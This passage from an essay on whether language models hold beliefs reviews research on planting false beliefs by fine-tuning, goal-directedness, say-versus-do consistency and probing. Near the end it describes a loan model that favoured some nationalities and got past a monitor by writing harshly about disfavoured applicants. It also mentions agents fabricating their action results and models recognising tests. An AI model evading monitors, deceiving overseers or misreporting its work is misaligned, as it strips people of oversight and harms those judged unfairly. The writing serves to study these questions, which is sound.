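They got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. It was then very hard to get Gemini to admit to being anything else, although strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak could do it. They conclude that the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, so "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. They reject the alternative that Gemini was only obeying its instructions, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. That isn't conclusive, since an obedient model might also give up a pretence more readily because people who ask for one usually expect it to end.

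We could try to define belief so that we can identify it without knowing the agent's goal. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, who wanted a formal account of deception, proposed that an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that it was true. To apply this to the woman, we compare what she does with what she would do if she saw rain falling. Her goal is the same in both cases, so we don't need to know what it is. The comparison is informative only if she would act differently on seeing a dry street. The monk with no preferences would sit still whether he saw rain or a dry street, so his behaviour could never reveal a belief about the weather.

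With language models, the difficulty is the observation. Text is the only way to show a chat model that it is raining, and the model may take the text as a report, an instruction or the opening of a story. Whichever way it takes the text, if it then talks about puddles, it is acting as though it had observed rain.

### Planting a false belief

Another way to test for belief is to try to create one and see how far its effects spread. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. Some contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical falsehoods or invented news. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

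They compared three methods:

- They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.
- They edited the parts of the network associated with the relevant facts.
- They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Prompting and fine-tuning both affected the answers, while direct editing mostly failed to. These effects are good evidence that the model used the claim, because one false claim changed its answers in suitable ways across tasks that had little else in common.

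The tasks varied more than the goals did, since the model was presumably trying to give a helpful answer in each. A more direct test would ask the model for the best cake and then for a cake burnt black. A model that believed the claim should choose 450°F for the first and something hotter for the second. A model that had only learned to produce "450" when asked about baking might give the same number both times.

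Slocum and colleagues tested whether prompted and fine-tuned models would keep a claim when challenged. In one test, they told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it, except for some of the most implausible claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Asking a fine-tuned reasoning model to think for longer made almost no difference.

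Slocum and colleagues take the prompted models' retreat as a sign that their underlying belief never changed, but the retreat alone doesn't seem enough to show this. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a bridge is closed, and changes her mind when a friend says he has just driven over it, did believe the newspaper for a while. Persistence is evidence of belief when the context changes in ways irrelevant to whether the claim is true, but a believer ought to respond to a good argument. The fairest comparison is with how the same model defends something it learned in the ordinary way. For example, a model that knew the usual temperature for baking a cake should also hold out against someone who said it was 450°F.

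Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on 200 ordinary true and false statements and then applied them to the planted claims. After either prompting or fine-tuning, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 facts it had already learned, and looked for any pattern that separated the false claims from the rest. They trained the probe on 59 subjects at a time and tested it on the remaining one. This probe, by contrast, picked out most of the planted falsehoods. It missed only the most plausible fine-tuned ones, which included every claim about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

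A detectable difference doesn't have to mean disbelief. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded partly to that. A person's memories of things she learned at school may also differ from her memories of things she learned last week, without her doubting either.

The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a passage that asserted the law, it correctly described the law as false. It is unclear which response, if either, reflected what the model believed.

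### Believing and going along

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger of Anthropic tried to build a single model that would believe whatever its prompt listed as a fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. They then put new false claims in the tag, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked the model to write a travel itinerary for Canada's capital and estimate the city's altitude.

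A response counted as showing belief if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. But under repeated challenge, the new model gave up its claims more often than models fine-tuned on one claim at a time.

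The rule about sources is debatable. A woman who cites the forecast as she fetches her umbrella still expects rain. Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the claim like something it had always known, which is a stricter requirement than belief. They also rewarded the model for acting on the claim without naming the source. This raised the scores further, but they point out that the model may have learned only not to mention the tag.

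The researchers therefore examined the trained model's activations with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations make the model more likely to produce later, whether or not it ever produces them. They measured how strongly the lens picked up words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original model, a false claim in the tag raised these words far above their usual level. In the trained model, it raised them hardly more than a true claim did. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't internally treating its output as false. It is weaker evidence of belief, because the boy absorbed in pretending to be an elephant may not be thinking "this is false" either.

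### Whether the agent is trying

The other unknown part of the triad is the goal. When a model does a task badly, it may have false beliefs, lack the ability, or not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the abilities and resources it has for a goal that someone gives it. They measure it as

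goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. It doesn't know the heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes, with some error each time. Picking two blocks at random gives an average tower of 16 cm. The researchers test how accurately the model estimates one block's height when that is its only task, and use its errors to predict how tall its towers would be if it measured with the same care here. If the predicted average is 17.8 cm and the actual average is 16.9 cm, the model gains 0.9 cm over random choice out of a predicted 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that was bad at measuring would build shorter towers, but it could still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring allowed.

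Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks of this kind. In some tasks, one action in five failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the work. Most of the models scored below 1. They often took too few measurements before building, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks. The scores are weak evidence about newer systems, because the models date from before April 2025 and the study left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions.

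The method matters more for belief than the scores do. A model that stacks the 6 cm block on the 10 cm one may have measured each block only once and misjudged their sizes. It would then have a false belief because it made too little effort, and someone who assumed it was doing its best would think the belief better justified than it was. But the score measures only effort towards the experimenter's goal, so a model whose own goal was to finish quickly might score 0.5 while pursuing that goal very efficiently.

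In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a behavioural test with probes. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through mazes to a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole maze shown to it as text. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model's choices seem to have depended on the task rather than on how particular mazes looked.

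They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. An interpreter could say that the agent falsely believed it would need the key, or that it liked keys. Picking up the key could also be a habit learned from the many stories and games in which keys turn out to matter.

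Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. That helps with the triad, because a step that is wrong in the real maze can be right in the maze as the model represents it. The agent would then be trying to reach the goal with a mistaken map. However, the probe had to be more flexible than the simplest kind, and the more a probe can compute, the more likely it is to work out a map that the model never used.

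The map also became less clear after the model wrote out its reasoning, when the activations carried more information about the next move. The agent could read the maze again at the next step, so it didn't need to keep the map. Whatever persisted through the whole task may have been in the text rather than in the network.

### What a model says and what it chooses

A doctor who says a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease should make decisions consistent with that estimate. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out what this consistency requires, even if we don't know how bad the doctor thinks each kind of error is.

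Suppose a model gives the same 30% probability of heart disease for each of 100 patients, but diagnoses it in 40 of them and not in the other 60. It may have chosen partly at random. If the 30% sums up everything it knows about whether they have the disease, the disease should be about equally common in both groups. If 24 of the 40 turn out to have it and only 6 of the 60, the model used information that its stated probability left out. Its preferences can't explain the difference, provided they concern only its decision and whether the patient is ill. So the researchers can avoid the trade-off between strength of belief and strength of desire that made the umbrella choices hard to interpret.

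The second requirement is that, as the stated probability goes up, the decisions shift towards those that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that a nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs could have made exactly those decisions if and only if both requirements hold.

The study tested two versions of GPT-5, one with more reasoning than the other, along with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. Each model gave the probability and its decision in separate conversations, so that it couldn't adjust one to match the other. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

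All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the first requirement, mostly by small margins. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-5 that reasoned more, 6% for the GPT-5 that reasoned less, and 15% for Llama. The uncertainty ranges for DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-5 that reasoned less included zero. On the second requirement, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with it, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly failed.

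A model can fail the first requirement without intending to deceive. If it reports 30% for every patient whose chances it puts between 25% and 35%, but acts on its more precise estimates, its decisions will contain more information than its reports. Passing wouldn't prove much either. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that stated probabilities and made decisions entirely at random would meet the first requirement, and a clever enough deceiver could meet both.

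The study didn't test what happens when the goal changes. Suppose we tell a model that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose the illness whenever the probability is above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. A model that estimates 30% should therefore diagnose the illness under the first instruction but not the second, and its estimate should stay at 30% under both. Yamin and colleagues checked a weaker kind of stability by asking for the probability again after telling the model that they would score its accuracy. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers simply repeated the question, while Llama's changed much more.

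Bryan Wilder, who took part in the study, thinks it is useful to describe language models as having beliefs, at least in simple tasks like these. He sees no way to ascribe beliefs without some standard of what a rational agent would do. That commits him to ascribing preferences too, but Yamin and colleagues' tests do not establish what those preferences are.

### Whether looking inside is enough

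Friedman and Duede argue that researchers who look for beliefs inside a model start at the wrong level. Their main reason is that a probe can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*, a state in which one treats something as true for practical purposes. For example, a nurse handles every blood sample as if it were infected, but if asked to bet on a particular sample, she would say it is almost certainly clean. While working, she accepts that the sample is infected, but she doesn't believe it.

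Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. We find out which one the nurse has by watching her at work, at home and at the betting table. Current probes are trained on sentences labelled true or false, and the labels don't record what is at stake. Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about people whose beliefs differ from one context to another. The model that used the inverse cube law in its calculations but rejected it in an essay might be a similar case, and a probe applied in only one of those settings would not reveal the difference.

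They borrow an analogy from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. We have to see birds fly before we can ask what feathers contribute. For language models, they likewise recommend varying a model's training, prompts, tools and conversation history and observing what it does before looking for mechanisms.

The best reply is that behavioural evidence has the same weakness. Sutradhar and Roger say that behaviour alone can't show whether their model believed a claim or went along with it, so they examined its internal states. Arghal and colleagues add that consistent failure may come from lack of ability, and that a system with other goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals. If the nurse knew that we were studying her, she might place her bets to match her gloves. Varying the situation helps less when a model can recognise a test,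 which is also when examining its internal states would be most valuable.

Researchers could also probe the same internal state in different contexts, changing the stakes each time. If the state stayed the same while the action changed, as with the umbrella woman on a day when she didn't mind getting wet, that would be evidence of belief. If the state changed with the stakes, acceptance would be the better description. Friedman and Duede say that designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself, but they don't call it impossible, and they agree that work on internal mechanisms can produce important results. They seem right that we need behaviour to say what role an internal state plays, but it doesn't follow that behaviour alone can settle whether that state is a belief.

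### Agents on long tasks

When an agent spends hours repairing software, its actions can cast doubt on what it says. For instance, it might report that a fault is fixed and then keep checking the same line of code. Its goal is also easier to guess, since someone has usually given it one, and researchers can change that goal while keeping the facts the same. They might ask one copy of the agent to make a program faster and another to make it easier to read, then see whether both rely on the same assumption about how the program works.

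Many agents also keep notes, which are much easier to alter than activations. A researcher can test whether an agent is using a note by altering it and watching whether the agent's behavior changes. If it does, the belief may belong to the agent with its notes and not to the language model.

Long tasks also allow more explanations of each action. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out that the monitor would notice an open reference to nationality, or it may equally have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain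 people, with no idea that a monitor existed. When agents exceed their authority, the record of their actions can leave it just as unclear whether they knew they were doing so.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest a way to tell the difference, using the example of a dog that whines at the door but only plays once outside. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more plausible. Similarly, we could tell the loan model that the monitor was switched off. If it then began to mention nationality, it had probably been taking the monitor into account. If nothing changed, it might have been acting from habit, or it might not have believed us.
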